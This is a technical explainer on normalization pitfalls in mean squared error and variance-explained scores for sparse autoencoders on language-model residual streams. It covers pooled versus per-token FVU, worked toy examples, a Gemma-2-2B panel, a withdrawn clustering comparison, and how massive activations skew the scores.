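# Normalization pitfalls in mean squared error and variance explained for residual-stream dictionaries

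## What do mean squared error and variance explained measure in a residual stream?

A language model such as GPT-2 or Gemma splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. Each layer of the model in turn computes an update and adds it to the token's vector. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, and its value at a particular layer and token an activation.

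A layer usually has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block (or MLP, for multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum et al., 2024) describes the residual stream as the bottleneck through which earlier layers communicate with later ones. Each block typically contributes only a small fraction of the stream, so an error that is large relative to one block's output is usually small relative to the stream. An error that is large relative to the whole stream harms everything the model computes afterwards.

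In Gemma 2, an open model family from Google DeepMind, every attention and feed-forward block begins and ends with an operation called RMSNorm. It divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor, so the block receives an input of standard size regardless of the original vector's length. Because the block receives a normalized copy, the vector in the stream keeps its length, which the architecture does not hold fixed across tokens or layers. A dictionary for the residual stream has to reconstruct this unnormalized vector.

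### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE), or dictionary, is a small separate network that rebuilds an activation as a sum of a few learned directions. Researchers train SAEs in the hope that each direction will correspond to something a person can recognize, such as a topic or a grammatical role. An SAE has an encoder and a decoder:

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}.$$

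The encoder turns an activation $\mathbf{x}$ with $d$ coordinates into a much longer list of non-negative weights, one for each direction in the dictionary. The decoder multiplies each direction (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$) by its weight, sums the results and adds a constant vector $\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$. Nearly all the weights are zero for any one token, and L0 is the average number of nonzero weights per token.

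SAE designs differ mainly in the function $\sigma$ and in how training keeps the weights sparse:

- ReLU with an L1 penalty sets negative values to zero and adds the sum of the weights to the training loss.
- TopK keeps the $k$ largest weights for each token and zeroes the rest.
- BatchTopK keeps the largest weights across a whole batch of tokens, $k$ per token on average, so some tokens get more than $k$ and others fewer.
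- JumpReLU learns a threshold for each direction and zeroes any weight below it.

In every case, the rest of the training loss is the squared difference between $\mathbf{x}$ and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$. Mean squared error is therefore both the usual score and the usual objective, so training and scoring give heavy weight to the same errors.

A reconstruction score means little without the L0. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for SAEs, that an infinitely wide SAE with an L0 of 1 could in theory reconstruct everything perfectly and still give no insight into the model. Their charts also include a baseline at the opposite extreme, based on principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions in a set of vectors and orders them by how much the vectors vary along each after subtracting their mean. The first direction, PC1, accounts for a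 share $w_1$ of the activations' total variance. Keeping all the components only rotates the data, so the reconstruction is perfect, but L0 is then about equal to $d$ and the representation is not sparse.

Activations vary unevenly across tokens and coordinates. Some tokenizers place a special beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token before the text. Models often use this token, and occasionally others, as an attention sink, a position that draws a large share of attention from later tokens regardless of its meaning. These positions also tend to have massive activations, in which a few coordinates are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) traces these values to early feed-forward layers, which write them into the stream to implement attention sinks, and finds that they can put most of the activations' variance along the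 first principal component (PC1). Squaring magnifies their effect on scores. A coordinate a hundred times larger than another contributes ten thousand times as much to the squared length, and the same percentage error in reconstructing it adds ten thousand times as much squared error.

### Mean squared error and its units

For $N$ tokens, the mean squared error (MSE) in its usual form for vectors is

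$$\text{MSE}_{\text{sum}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\lVert \mathbf{x}_t - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_t\rVert^2 .$$

The double bars denote ordinary Euclidean length, so this formula adds up the squared error over all $d$ coordinates and averages only over tokens. Much SAE code averages over coordinates as well, which gives

$$\text{MSE}_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{d}\,\text{MSE}_{\text{sum}} .$$

A programming library's default averaging function will average over coordinates without any warning. Bloom released one of the early public sets of residual-stream dictionaries in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (February 2024). In the comments, Bloom and another researcher, who had trained dictionaries on the small model Pythia-70M, tried to work out why they got different MSEs for the same dictionaries. Most of the disagreement arose because Bloom's code divided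 the error by the variance of the batch. But the other researcher also noticed that both of them had mistakenly averaged over coordinates, which made their MSEs too small by a factor equal to the width of the model's vectors, 768 for GPT-2 small and 512 for Pythia-70M.

Whether squared error is summed or averaged over the $d$ coordinates doesn't affect how dictionaries for a single model rank. Between the two models, the choice would change the comparison by a factor of 1.5, because one model's vectors have 1.5 times as many coordinates. It also affects the L1 coefficient used in training. Suppose the loss is the coordinate-averaged error plus $\lambda$ times an L1 penalty. Multiplying the whole loss by $d$ turns the first term into the summed error and the penalty's coefficient into $d\lambda$, without changing the best solution. *GPT2 Small SAEs*, the model card for Bloom's dictionaries,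 lists an L1 coefficient of 0.00008. The same balance with summed error would require a coefficient of about 0.061. Two papers can therefore report very different coefficients for the same balance between error and penalty.

MSE is measured in squared activation units, so doubling every activation and every reconstruction quadruples it, even though the SAE is no better or worse. Whether an MSE of 1.54 is good or bad therefore depends on the size of the activations the SAE had to reconstruct.

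### Fraction of variance unexplained

The standard remedy is to divide by the error of a trivial competitor that ignores the token and always outputs the dataset mean $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$. The result is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), here in its pooled form, which both Lieberum and colleagues and Delisle and Tan use:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\sum_t \lVert \mathbf{x}_t - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_t\rVert^2}{\sum_t \lVert \mathbf{x}_t - \bar{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2}.$$

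Variance explained is one minus this number. The factor $1/d$ cancels if it appears above and below the line, and so does any common rescaling of the activations. (Some software computes the ratio token by token, or coordinate by coordinate, and averages afterwards; those are different quantities under the same name.)

An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction. An FVU of 1 means that the SAE does no better than always guessing the mean. An SAE gets this score if its weights are all zero and its constant vector $\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$ equals the mean. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026), a study of models that link images and text, points out that FVU exceeds 1 whenever the total squared error of the reconstructions is larger than that of the mean.

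A toy case with two coordinates and four tokens shows how far apart these numbers can lie. Let the activations be (9, 0), (11, 0), (10, 1) and (10, −1). Their mean is (10, 0), and each sits at a squared distance of 1 from it. Now take an SAE that always lands halfway between the mean and the true activation. Its squared error is 0.25 on every token, so:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| MSE, summed over coordinates | 0.25 |
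| MSE, averaged over coordinates | 0.125 |
| FVU | 25% |
| Squared error as a share of average squared length | about 0.25% |

The last two rows have the same numerator. The average squared length of these activations is 101, nearly all of it due to the mean, while their variance is 1. An SAE that always output the mean would leave about 1% of the squared length and 100% of the variance unexplained. One that always output the zero vector would have an FVU of 101.

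Neither MSE nor FVU depends on what the language model does with the reconstruction. An error of a given squared length counts the same in FVU whether or not later layers are sensitive to it. To measure the effect on the model's predictions, researchers replace the activation with the reconstruction and record how much the next-token loss increases. Lieberum and colleagues use this increase as their primary measure of fidelity and FVU as a secondary one, because FVU doesn't measure how errors affect predictions.

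### A real case: layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B

Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAEs, shows scores for many public dictionaries. The scores below come from its page *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, which covers a JumpReLU SAE for the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. This SAE is part of Gemma Scope, a collection that Lieberum and colleagues released. It has 16,384 directions, about 80 of which are active on an average token.

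| Score | Value |
|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 1.54 |
| Input norm (length of the activation) | 149 |
| Output norm (length of the reconstruction) | 138 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.92 |
| L2 ratio (output length over input length) | 0.92 |
| Explained variance | 0.75 |
| Next-token loss, original model | 2.94 |
| Next-token loss, with the SAE's reconstruction | 3.05 |

The splice cost is 0.11. The MSE is harder to interpret, because the panel does not state whether 1.54 is a sum or an average over coordinates. The other rows settle it. An activation of length 149 has a squared length of 22,201. If 1.54 were the summed error, the SAE would miss less than a hundredth of one percent of that, and the cosine similarity between activation and reconstruction would be practically 1 instead of 0.92. So 1.54 is an average over coordinates. Gemma-2-2B's residual stream has 2,304 of them, and the summed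 error is

$$1.54 \times 2{,}304 \approx 3{,}548, \qquad \frac{3{,}548}{149^2} \approx 0.16 .$$

The SAE misses about 16% of the squared length of a typical activation. This is approximate because 149 is the average length, and the calculation should use the average squared length. The average of the squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so the true share is somewhat below 16% if activation lengths vary much across tokens.

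There is an independent check. For any two vectors, the squared distance between them depends only on their lengths and the angle between them. With $r$ for the L2 ratio and $c$ for the cosine similarity,

$$\frac{\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2}{\lVert \mathbf{x}\rVert^2} = 1 + r^2 - 2rc .$$

Setting both to 0.92 gives about 15%. The inputs are again averages, and rounding the cosine to two decimals can shift the result by about one percentage point either way, so the two methods agree as closely as can be expected.

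And yet the explained variance on the same panel is 0.75, which leaves 25% unexplained, not 15 or 16%. If the numerator is the same 3,548, the divisor must be about 14,200 instead of 22,200. Some gap of this kind is to be expected. Variance counts distance from the mean activation and squared length counts distance from zero, and the two differ by exactly the squared length of the mean:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_t \lVert \mathbf{x}_t\rVert^2 = \lVert \bar{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_t \lVert \mathbf{x}_t - \bar{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2 .$$

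If the panel's figure is one minus the pooled FVU, the mean must account for the missing 8,000 or so, about 36% of the average squared length. That is possible, but the panel gives no way to confirm it. The documentation doesn't help much either. The post in which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) introduced the beta version of *SAEBench* describes explained variance only as how much of the variability in the data the model captures, with no formula. Stefan Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher who compared SAE scores from Neuronpedia with those of a simple clustering method, noted that the site's definition was not the conventional one. If so, 14,200 may not be the variance of these activations, and the 0.75 can't be converted back into an amount of error without knowing what the software divided by.

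## Which variance should the error be divided by?

The 0.75 on the Neuronpedia panel could be a pooled score or an average of ratios computed for each token or each coordinate. The same reconstructions can score 99% under one formula and 70% under another.

### Pooled, per-token and per-dimension FVU

Write $e_t = \lVert \mathbf{x}_t - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_t\rVert^2$ for the squared error on token $t$, and $v_t = \lVert \mathbf{x}_t - \bar{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2$ for that token's squared distance from the dataset mean. Then

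$$\text{FVU}_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{\sum_t e_t}{\sum_t v_t}, \qquad \text{FVU}_{\text{token}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_t \frac{e_t}{v_t}.$$

Multiplying and dividing each $e_t$ in the pooled numerator by $v_t$ shows how the two are related:

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{pooled}} = \sum_t \left(\frac{v_t}{\sum_s v_s}\right)\frac{e_t}{v_t}.$$

The factors in parentheses add up to one, so pooled FVU is a weighted average of the per-token ratios. Each token's weight is its share of the total squared distance from the mean, so a token ten times as far from the mean as another has a hundred times the weight. Per-token FVU averages the same ratios with equal weights.

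The same step works for coordinates. Let $E_j$ be the squared error in coordinate $j$, summed over tokens, and $V_j$ the squared deviation from the mean in that coordinate, also summed over tokens. Squared length is a sum over coordinates, so the $E_j$ add up to the same total error as the $e_t$, and the $V_j$ to the same total variance as the $v_t$. This gives

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{pooled}} = \sum_j \left(\frac{V_j}{\sum_k V_k}\right)\frac{E_j}{V_j}, \qquad \text{FVU}_{\text{dim}} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_j \frac{E_j}{V_j}.$$

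Here the weight on each coordinate's ratio is its share of the variance.

The gap between the pooled and per-token versions depends on a single covariance. With $r_t = e_t/v_t$ and $\bar v$ for the average of the $v_t$,

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{pooled}} = \text{FVU}_{\text{token}} + \frac{\text{Cov}(v_t, r_t)}{\bar v}.$$

Pooled FVU equals the mean per-token error ratio exactly when that ratio is uncorrelated with the token's squared distance from the mean. If the SAE does proportionally better on distant tokens, the covariance is negative and pooled FVU is lower. Training on squared error encourages this, because a bad reconstruction of a very distant token adds a lot to the loss.

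Rotating the coordinate system changes no lengths and no distances, so it leaves pooled and per-token FVU alone. Per-dimension FVU depends on which directions happen to serve as axes. The versions also differ in when a divisor can approach zero:

| Version | Weight on each ratio | After a rotation | Divisor near zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Share of total variance | Unchanged | Only if all activations are nearly identical |
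| Per-token | $1/N$ | Unchanged | For any token very close to the mean |
| Per-dimension | $1/d$ | Changes | For any coordinate that hardly varies |

### One extreme token among a hundred

In an invented example of 100 tokens, 99 are ordinary, each with a squared distance of 200 from the mean and a squared error of 60, which gives a ratio of 0.30. The last token is extreme, with a squared distance of 1,000,000 and a squared error of 1,000, which gives a ratio of 0.001. A BOS token at the start of every 100-token text would also be one token in 100.

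$$\text{FVU}_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{99 \times 60 + 1{,}000}{99 \times 200 + 1{,}000{,}000} = \frac{6{,}940}{1{,}019{,}800} \approx 0.007$$

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{token}} = \frac{99 \times 0.30 + 0.001}{100} \approx 0.297$$

Pooled variance explained is 99.3% and per-token variance explained is 70.3%. The ordinary tokens account for 86% of the error but less than 2% of the variance, so the pooled score reflects almost entirely how well the dictionary reconstructs one token.

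Now drop the extreme token and recompute the mean. Since every remaining token had a ratio of 0.30, one might expect 70%. The answer is about 39%. The extreme token had pulled the mean towards itself, and this made the ordinary tokens look more spread out than they are. Displacements from a mean sum to zero, so the 99 ordinary tokens together have to balance a displacement of length 1,000. Their own average must then lie $1{,}000/99 \approx 10.1$ away from the dataset mean. That offset contributes $10.1^2 \approx 102$ to their average squared distance of 200, and only the other 98 is spread among the ordinary tokens themselves. With the error still at 60,

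$$\text{FVU} = \frac{60}{98} \approx 0.61 .$$

In the simplest arrangement with these numbers, all the ordinary tokens have the same coordinate along the extreme token's direction, and their error lies entirely in other directions. Every ordinary token's squared distance then falls from 200 to 98, so the pooled and per-token scores agree at 39%. The pooled score doesn't depend on this arrangement, because 200 splits into 98 and 102 by the same identity that separated squared length into variance and the squared length of the mean, and that identity holds wherever the ordinary tokens lie.

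Per-token averaging only partly reduces the effect of extreme tokens. It cuts the extreme token's own weight to 1%, but that token still shifts the mean, which is used to compute every other token's divisor. Collecting more text doesn't help if extreme tokens stay equally common, because the shift in the mean depends on their share of the data.

The choice of formula can also reverse the ranking of two SAEs. Call the original SAE A, and suppose a second SAE, B, has an error of 40 on each ordinary token and 5,000 on the extreme one.

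| Variance explained | SAE A | SAE B |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 99.3% | 99.1% |
| Per-token | 70.3% | 80.2% |
| Pooled, extreme token dropped | 39% | 59% |

SAE B is better on 99 tokens out of 100 and has the lower pooled score.

Per-token FVU also has a weakness, because a token very close to the mean can dominate the average. Suppose SAE A's hundred tokens are joined by one more, at a squared distance of 1 from the mean and with the usual error of 60. Its ratio is 60, which lowers per-token variance explained from 70.3% to 11%, while the pooled score moves by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. Tokens this close to the mean should be rare in a space of hundreds of coordinates, since their deviations in all of them would have to be small at once, but the formula does not exclude them.

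### One large coordinate among a thousand

The same thing can happen across coordinates. If one coordinate has a variance of 10,000 and an FVU of 0.001, and 999 others each have a variance of 1 and an FVU of 0.4, the error is 10 in the first coordinate and 0.4 in each of the others.

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{10 + 999 \times 0.4}{10{,}000 + 999} = \frac{409.6}{10{,}999} \approx 0.037$$

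$$\text{FVU}_{\text{dim}} = \frac{0.001 + 999 \times 0.4}{1{,}000} \approx 0.40$$

The pooled score says that the SAE explains 96% of the variance. In the typical coordinate it explains 60%.

The per-dimension figure depends on the choice of axes. Suppose that neither the activations nor the errors are correlated across coordinates, and that we rotate the axes so that the large direction points equally along all thousand of the new ones. Each new coordinate has a thousandth of the large variance plus nearly all of one small variance, about 11.0 in total, and its error, calculated the same way, is about 0.41. The ratio is 0.037 in every coordinate, so the rotation cuts per-dimension FVU, the average of these ratios, from 0.40 to 0.037, even though the activations and reconstructions are the same vectors.

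This disqualifies the per-dimension version if any rotation of the residual stream would do as well, because a score that depends on the axes is then arbitrary. But in practice large values often sit in a few fixed coordinates, which suggests that the model's own axes are special. Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, found this in FLUX.1, a transformer that generates images. The first few dozen principal components held most of the variance of its residual stream, to a degree they thought would be unusual in a text model. The dimensions with most of the variance also lined up with individual coordinates, which they called perplexing.

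Their SAEs also show why someone might want equal weights. An SAE trained on the raw activations could explain more than 60% of the variance while over 99% of its directions were dead, meaning they never became active. The remaining directions were concentrated in the small subspace that held the variance. Shabalin and colleagues got dead directions below 30% by rotating the activations onto their principal components and rescaling each component to unit variance before training. This rescaling makes all the $V_j$ equal, so the pooled weights become $1/d$ and pooled FVU equals per-dimension FVU along the principal components. Pooled FVU in the rescaled space is therefore a per-dimension score for the original activations.

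### The clustering comparison of 2025

In 2025, a mismatch between pooled and per-token scores produced a striking result that later had to be withdrawn. In a LessWrong note in *StefanHex's Shortform*, Heimersheim asked what we can conclude when SAEs explain most of the variance in a model's activations. This might be evidence that activations are sums of a few directions, or the activations might just form clusters, in which case any decent clustering method should score just as well.

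The test used k-means clustering, which places a fixed number of centers among the activations and replaces each activation with the nearest center. Each token uses only one center, so L0 is 1 and no directions are summed. The 512-dimensional activations came from layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, and the test used 4,096 or 16,384 clusters to match the SAEs available for those layers. Heimersheim computed the clustering scores and took the SAE scores from Neuronpedia. Clustering appeared to explain up to 90% of the variance, and only SAEs with an L0 above 100 matched it.

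Josh Engels, another interpretability researcher, couldn't reproduce this. In a comment under Heimersheim's note, Engels reported 60% variance explained on Pythia, which rose to 72% with the formula from Heimersheim's code. That formula didn't subtract the mean in the divisor. When Heimersheim reran the numbers with the mean subtracted, variance explained with 4,096 clusters fell from 88.9% to 85.7% in layer 3 and from 80.4% to 72.0% in layer 4. Omitting the mean made less difference than a second mistake, which was to compare pooled clustering scores with the SAE scores on Neuronpedia. Those SAE scores came from SAEBench's code, which averaged per-token ratios.

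Once the pooled definition applied to every point, k-means explained 72 to 87% of the variance, comparable to basic SAEs but clearly below the better ones, which often exceed 90%. Heimersheim marked the original text as no longer true and concluded that the corrected result was not evidence for or against SAEs. A mixed baseline that combined some principal components with clustering performed roughly as well as basic SAEs. In layer 4, keeping 100 components raised the score from 72.0% to 86.0%, but it also raised the number of active directions per token from one to about 101.

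SAELens, a library for training and scoring SAEs, used the same per-token formula as SAEBench. For each token, the code computes a residual sum of squares and a total sum of squares over the token's coordinates, then divides one by the other. A separate line further down averages these ratios across tokens. The formula was easy to mistake for the pooled version, as at least one reader of the thread did, because the textbook formula contains the same two kinds of sums.

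One commenter thought this had to be a bug, because the result isn't a fraction of the variance and the divisors can easily be zero or close to it. Heimersheim also considered the pooled formula the sensible one, but had the impression that people treated the two as alternative definitions. The note had also reported that the two versions were approximately proportional across the SAEs plotted. The factor differed between layers 3 and 4, but within a layer both formulas would rank the SAEs in much the same order.

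The proportionality has a simple explanation. Suppose the error of SAE $s$ on token $t$ is $c_s\, g_t$, where $c_s$ is the SAE's overall error level and $g_t$ is a difficulty that the token has for every SAE. With bars for averages over tokens,

$$\frac{\text{FVU}_{\text{token}}}{\text{FVU}_{\text{pooled}}} = \frac{\overline{(g/v)}\;\bar v}{\bar g}.$$

The SAE's term $c_s$ cancels, so the factor depends only on the layer's tokens. It is constant within a layer but can differ between layers. Heimersheim's narrower explanation was that the SAEs do not perform systematically better or worse on tokens near the mean. If that means that $g_t$ is unrelated to $v_t$, the factor simplifies to $\bar v\,\overline{(1/v)}$, which is never below 1. If half of a layer's tokens are at squared distance 100 and half at 300, the factor is $200 \times 0.00667 \approx 1.33$. If they are at 190 and 210, it is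 barely above 1.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a linear function of the activation predicts over 90% of the norm of the SAE's error. The size of the error therefore varies systematically between tokens, and it would be surprising if it were unrelated to distance from the mean. Engels and colleagues also found that error norms on individual tokens change very predictably as SAEs grow, which fits the looser assumption that how hard a token is to reconstruct depends on the token rather than the SAE. That assumption is enough to make per-token FVU proportional to pooled FVU, but it can fail when one SAE reconstructs some kinds of token better at the expense of others. In the example above, per-token FVU is about 44 times pooled FVU for SAE A and only 23 times for SAE B.

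The commenter was right that an average of per-token ratios should not be called a fraction of the variance, even if it is proportional to one on some layers. The average is still a defensible metric, since it keeps a few far-off tokens from supplying nearly all the weight. The worry about tiny divisors is sound in principle, but the near-proportionality on Pythia-70M suggests that they did not dominate the scores there. None of these points makes the clustering result valid, because it compared a pooled score for one method with per-token scores for the other.

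The episode also affects how to read the Gemma-2-2B panel, where an explained variance of 0.75 implied a divisor of about 14,200. If that score is a per-token average, and if error is unrelated to distance from the mean, then 14,200 is the harmonic mean of the squared distances. The variance is their ordinary mean, which is never smaller than the harmonic mean, so the variance would be at least 14,200 and the pooled score at least 0.75. The pooled score could hardly be much above 0.84, because the variance can't exceed the average squared length.

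Heimersheim was in touch with SAEBench's developers about changing the formula or offering both, and expected to do the same for SAELens. The libraries' descriptions are little help in identifying which formula produced a score. Decode Research's *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, the tutorial for SAELens, lists explained variance among the metrics logged during training but gives no formula. The definition can be found in the evaluation code of the exact release that produced the score. The hundred-token example can also be used to test which formula a function implements. Given activations and reconstructions with those distances and errors, a pooled function returns 99.3% and a per-token function returns 70.3%.

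This problem affects the main results in SAEBench less, because the paper compares SAE designs by loss recovered. Replacing the activation with zeros increases next-token loss, and loss recovered is the fraction of that increase that the reconstruction avoids, so calculating it doesn't require a variance.

Papers differ in how clearly they state their formula. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026) gives the pooled, mean-centered formula and lists a tokenwise relative error as a separate metric. *VASAE* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method that ties dictionary directions to words in the model's vocabulary, reports variance explained of 0.965 for GPT-2 small and 0.931 for Llama-3.1-8B. Its main text describes the metric as scale-normalized reconstruction quality and leaves the formula to an appendix. Readers need that formula to compare these scores with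 another paper's, since a change of formula can easily move a score by more than the 0.034 difference between the two models.

### Centering, batch means, offsets and correlation

Even when two people agree to pool, they can disagree about what goes above and below the line. Leaving out the mean, as Heimersheim's first code did, replaces the variance with the average squared length. The numerator stays the same, so

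$$\text{FVU}_{\text{uncentered}} = \text{FVU}_{\text{pooled}} \times \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{average squared length}}.$$

The clustering logs include both versions, so the last factor can be calculated. In layer 3, the unexplained fraction was 0.1113 without centering and 0.1432 with it, a ratio of 0.78. The run with 16,384 clusters gives 0.0980 and 0.1260, also a ratio of 0.78, as expected if the factor depends on the layer and not on the reconstruction. In layer 4, both runs give 0.70. The mean activation therefore accounts for about 22% of the average squared length in layer 3 and 30% in layer 4. A reconstruction that always output the mean would get those percentages as its uncentered variance explained, instead of zero. Leaving out the centering doesn't change rankings within a layer, but it inflates variance explained more in layer 4 than in layer 3.

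Some code subtracts the mean of the current batch instead of the dataset mean. Bloom's early GPT-2 code, for example, divided by the variance of the batch. For a batch of $B$ independently drawn tokens, the expected squared distance from the batch mean is $1 - 1/B$ times the true variance. With 4,096 tokens, the difference is a negligible 0.02%. With eight tokens, an FVU of 0.30 becomes roughly 0.34, and with one token the divisor is zero.

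Subtracting the batch mean can shrink the divisor substantially at any batch size if the tokens in a batch come from the same document, because those tokens are not independent draws. Suppose the total variance is 200, of which 40 comes from differences between document means. If every batch is one document, subtracting the batch mean removes that 40 and leaves a divisor of 160. An error of 60 then gives an FVU of 0.375 instead of 0.30. Shuffling tokens across documents before forming batches avoids this.

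Averaging scores across batches also brings back the weighting problem, even if the code pools correctly within each batch and uses the dataset mean throughout. If the hundred tokens from SAE A's example are split into ten batches of ten, nine batches have an FVU of 0.30 and the one with the extreme token has an FVU of 0.0015. Their average gives 73.0% variance explained, much nearer to the per-token 70.3% than to the pooled 99.3%. This procedure gives per-token FVU when each batch holds one token, and pooled FVU when a single batch holds all of them. Accumulating the numerator and the divisor over all batches and dividing at the end avoids the problem.

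A subtler variant changes the numerator. It uses the variance of the error in place of its mean square, and with $\bar{\mathbf{e}}$ for the average error vector the two differ by

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_t \lVert \mathbf{x}_t - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_t\rVert^2 - \text{Var}(\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}) = \lVert \bar{\mathbf{e}}\rVert^2 .$$

A constant offset in every reconstruction therefore doesn't change the score under this variant. It is easy to confuse the variance of the residuals with their mean square when describing the formula in words. Heimersheim's own note calls the numerator of the pooled formula the variance of the residuals, but the printed formula uses the mean square. On the training data the difference should be small. If the constant vector $\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$ appears only in the decoder, squared error is lowest when the errors average to zero, so a well-trained SAE has little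 offset left. The same SAE can have an offset on a different kind of text or on a fine-tuned version of the model, which are cases where people particularly want to know whether it still works.

Shabalin and colleagues use two measures in the same paper. They use ordinary FVU, with typical values from 0.1 to 0.5, to build one type of dictionary. To report reconstruction quality, they use a "variance explained" based on the squared correlation between activations and reconstructions in each coordinate. The two measures need not add up to one. They would in ordinary least-squares regression, where the fit gives the predictions the right offset and scale, but an SAE's reconstructions can be wrong in either. For a single coordinate, squared correlation is the variance explained after the best possible correction of the form $a\hat{x} + b$, so it is never lower than the uncorrected score.

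The four-token example from the start shows how much these variants can differ. Its SAE reconstructs each activation as the midpoint between the mean and the true activation. The right-hand column is for the same reconstructions with (1, 0) added to each.

| Variance explained | Halfway SAE | With the offset |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 75% | −25% |
| Pooled, no centering | 99.75% | 98.8% |
| Variance of the error as numerator | 75% | 75% |
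| Squared correlation | 100% | 100% |

With the offset, the SAE is worse than a constant guess, and only the ordinary pooled score shows it.

The worse an SAE's reconstructions are scaled, the more squared correlation overstates their quality. It overstates SAEs trained with an L1 penalty the most, because the penalty lowers the weights of active directions and so tends to leave reconstructions too short, a problem known as shrinkage. But a reconstruction can be shorter than the activation and still be well scaled. For a given cosine similarity $c$ between the two, the squared error as a fraction of the activation's squared length is $1 + r^2 - 2rc$, which is smallest when the length ratio $r$ equals $c$. Both are 0.92 for the Gemma-2-2B dictionary, so stretching its reconstructions to the full length of the activations would increase the error.

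## How much can a few tokens change the score?

In the hundred-token example, the distance from the extreme token to the ordinary tokens was about a hundred times the ordinary tokens' spread around their own mean. Language models do produce tokens like this. In GPT-2 small, coordinate 447 of the residual stream reaches about 3,000 at the first position of a text, while values at later positions are typically about a hundred times smaller. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) named these values in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* and found some that were 100,000 times larger than other activations.

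A first token at a distance of 3,000 from the mean has a squared distance of nine million. In one sample of GPT-2 activations that Delisle and Tan used, about 1.3% of the tokens were first in their sequence, so first tokens alone should add roughly 117,000 to the average squared distance from the mean. PC1 held 96.7% of the variance in that sample, which leaves about 4,000 for all the other components combined. When Delisle and Tan dropped the first position and refitted PC1, its share of the variance fell to 3.9%.

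### How a model produces massive activations

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, followed the largest coordinates through several Llama and Qwen models. The values jump at one or two early feed-forward blocks. They stay level through the middle layers because each block only adds to the stream, and the middle blocks add two to three orders of magnitude less to these coordinates. Near the end, late blocks cancel the massive values by adding values of the opposite sign.

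In Qwen2.5-7B, Sun, Canziani and colleagues located the jump in the feed-forward blocks of the fourth and fifth layers. Using a different method, Delisle and Tan looked for the earlier feed-forward blocks that wrote most strongly along PC1 of a middle layer, and found the same two. Removing the PC1 part of the fourth layer's feed-forward output raised the model's next-token loss from 2.58 to 10.11, while removing a random direction left it at 2.58.

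Most recent models use a feed-forward block with a gate:

$$\text{FFN}(\mathbf{h}) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\mathbf{h}) \odot W_{\text{up}}\mathbf{h}\big).$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the normalized copy of the token's vector and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. The input enters twice, so where both products are large, the output grows with the square of the input. In Llama 2 7B, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that each coordinate $k$ with a massive value approximately follows

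$$\text{FFN}(\mathbf{h})_k \approx \lambda_k\,(\mathbf{s}\cdot\mathbf{h})^2 ,$$

with nearly the same direction $\mathbf{s}$ for all of these coordinates and an unusually large factor $\lambda_k$. A token whose normalized vector points along $\mathbf{s}$ sets off all of them together, in fixed proportions. Most tokens have almost no component along $\mathbf{s}$.

The first token reaches this state because it can attend only to itself. Each attention block therefore applies the same linear map to it in every text, and in the early layers these maps turn its vector towards $\mathbf{s}$. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues placed each vocabulary item in the first position, over 98% of them developed massive activations in all seven models tested. The exceptions were mostly rare characters whose embeddings had barely changed during training. Periods and newlines can reach the same state because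 early attention heads give most of their weight to the token itself. A long run of one repeated token can also cause massive activations in some models, since averaging over identical copies gives the same result as attending to a single one.

These tokens then serve as attention sinks. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token has information useful to that head. RMSNorm turns every token with massive activations into nearly the same vector, because a few of its coordinates are much larger than the rest. The sink tokens therefore provide a target for attention that hardly changes from text to text.

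Researchers still disagree about the trigger. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, tested six models and found that SiLU left its inputs nearly unchanged, as the formula above requires, in only one of them. They trace the jump to a single coordinate of the block's input. In Llama-3.2-1B this is coordinate 894, which had a value of 8.8 at the first token in their example while every other coordinate stayed below 2. When they fed the block random vectors, moving the largest entry to coordinate 894 produced massive outputs, but moving it to either of two other coordinates did not. This is good evidence that coordinate 894 triggers the massive outputs in that model. In both accounts, though, an early feed-forward block squares a moderately large input, so the effect on reconstruction scores is the same.

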